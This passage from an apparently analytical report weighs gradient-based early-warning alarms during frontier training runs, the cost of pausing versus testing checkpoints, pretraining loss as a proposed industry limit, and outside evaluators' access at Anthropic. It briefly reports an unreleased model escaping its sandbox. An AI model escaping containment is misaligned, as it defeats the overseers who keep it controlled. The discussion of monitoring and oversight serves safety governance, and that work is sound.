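The training state, made up of the parameters and Adam's two running averages, totals 840 GB and takes 84 seconds to save at 10 GB per second. Testing the model takes much longer, partly because a model that has only been pretrained may not follow instructions. Evaluators may have to fine-tune it before they can tell whether it lacks an ability or didn't understand the question.

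In this run, the median warning of 975 steps in Howe's original experiment would last 2.7 hours, while the loss alarm's 50 steps would last about eight minutes. Either would leave time to save a checkpoint, but not to finish the 12-hour tests before the event. However, step counts from two-layer models may not apply to large runs. Under Howe's later rule, the event comes at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. If the rule held in a large run, an alarm on day 30 would give between 3.3 and 10.8 days of warning, enough to run the tests and make a decision, and perhaps to involve outside evaluators.

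An alarm would still give little warning of abilities that appear early. The Pythia models learned to copy after about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. At the same fraction of a 90-day run, copying would appear after roughly 15 hours, and an alarm at 84% of that time would give about two and a half hours of warning.

The operator could instead pause first and test afterwards. The lead then has to cover only the decision to pause, which a standing rule could make almost immediate. But false alarms become expensive, because pausing a run that uses 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each costs $480,000 a day. At the 4.6% precision calculated earlier for a good threshold and a 1% event rate, the operator would pause about 22 times for each real event, costing about $10.4 million in total if each pause lasted a day. Testing a saved checkpoint on 100 processors for a day, without stopping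 the run, would cost about $104,000 per real event. An imperfect alarm is therefore easier to justify as a trigger for extra tests than for a pause.

In the best-known recent case of a developer pausing training, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. That decision was based on something the model had already done, not on a gradient alarm. An early warning would have to lead to a similar decision before any incident, so the people making it would need more confidence in the signal than current studies can provide.

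### Loss as a proposed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed pretraining loss as a simpler measure for shared decisions about training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) publishes the company's record of this loss and argues that developers should use it to compare models and inform safety standards. The post calls the measure log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token, and perplexity is its exponential. If the logarithm is natural, a log-perplexity of 0.69 means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

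*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities as models enter the range from about 0.70 down to 0.68, but does not know what they will be. The limit is therefore a warning about general capability, unlike Howe's alarm, which predicts one ability.

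Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, analysed OpenAI's record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Successive models would take about 11 months to cross Pachocki's 0.02-wide range at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the later one. If the faster rate continues, developers would have far less time between one limit and the next to reach a safety milestone.

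This record has one point for each model, so it shows progress between models but not the course of any single run. Although the measure is simple, the sharp bend in the record is hard to interpret because it has several possible causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape is a measurement artifact and notes that the test set is small, but doubts that an artifact explains it.

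Loss is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a sentence, for a total loss of 27, but one splits it into 30 tokens and the other into 40. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.675, so only the second falls below a limit of 0.68, although both predict the sentence equally well. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

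A more serious objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress over that period came from later training and from reasoning models. A limit on pretraining loss alone would have missed that progress, as would a gradient monitor used only during pretraining.

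Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing his company's loss curve as well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for limits. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman preferred caps on compute or delays before deployment, and argued that a developer could easily raise a model's measured loss without reducing the abilities that matter.

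A gradient measure could in principle be one of the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal, but it would be harder to standardise than loss. Developers can agree on a text and measure how well each model predicts it, whereas the spectral edge ratio depends on the window, the batch size, the optimizer and the learning rate. Two equally capable models could have very different ratios only because their developers trained them differently.

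### Access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator checking a gradient alarm would need the series, the record of training settings and the checkpoints from around the time of the alarm. The evaluator could not tell from the series alone whether a new capability or a learning-rate cut had caused the alarm. The evaluator could also use the checkpoints to recompute some of the projected updates and check whether the company had recorded them correctly.

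Publishing these records would carry risks even if they were compressed. Nobody could reconstruct 70 billion parameters from 200 random projections, but the lengths of the projected updates could reveal warm-up, learning-rate cuts and restarts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot share publicly. Instead, the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. A team from METR has access similar to an employee's.

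This arrangement could suit a gradient monitor, because the evaluators might inspect the series without releasing it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that embedded evaluators should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

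The public may still see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions had occurred and describe many of them in general terms. If METR based a warning on gradient data, outsiders might learn of its concern but be unable to check the signal or its false-alarm rate.

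Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Gyges argues that METR lacks the independence and staff to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The objection about authority applies especially to early warnings. A published report can influence whether a finished model is released, but an alarm that gives a few hours' warning requires a response agreed before the run begins, including who may order a test or a pause.
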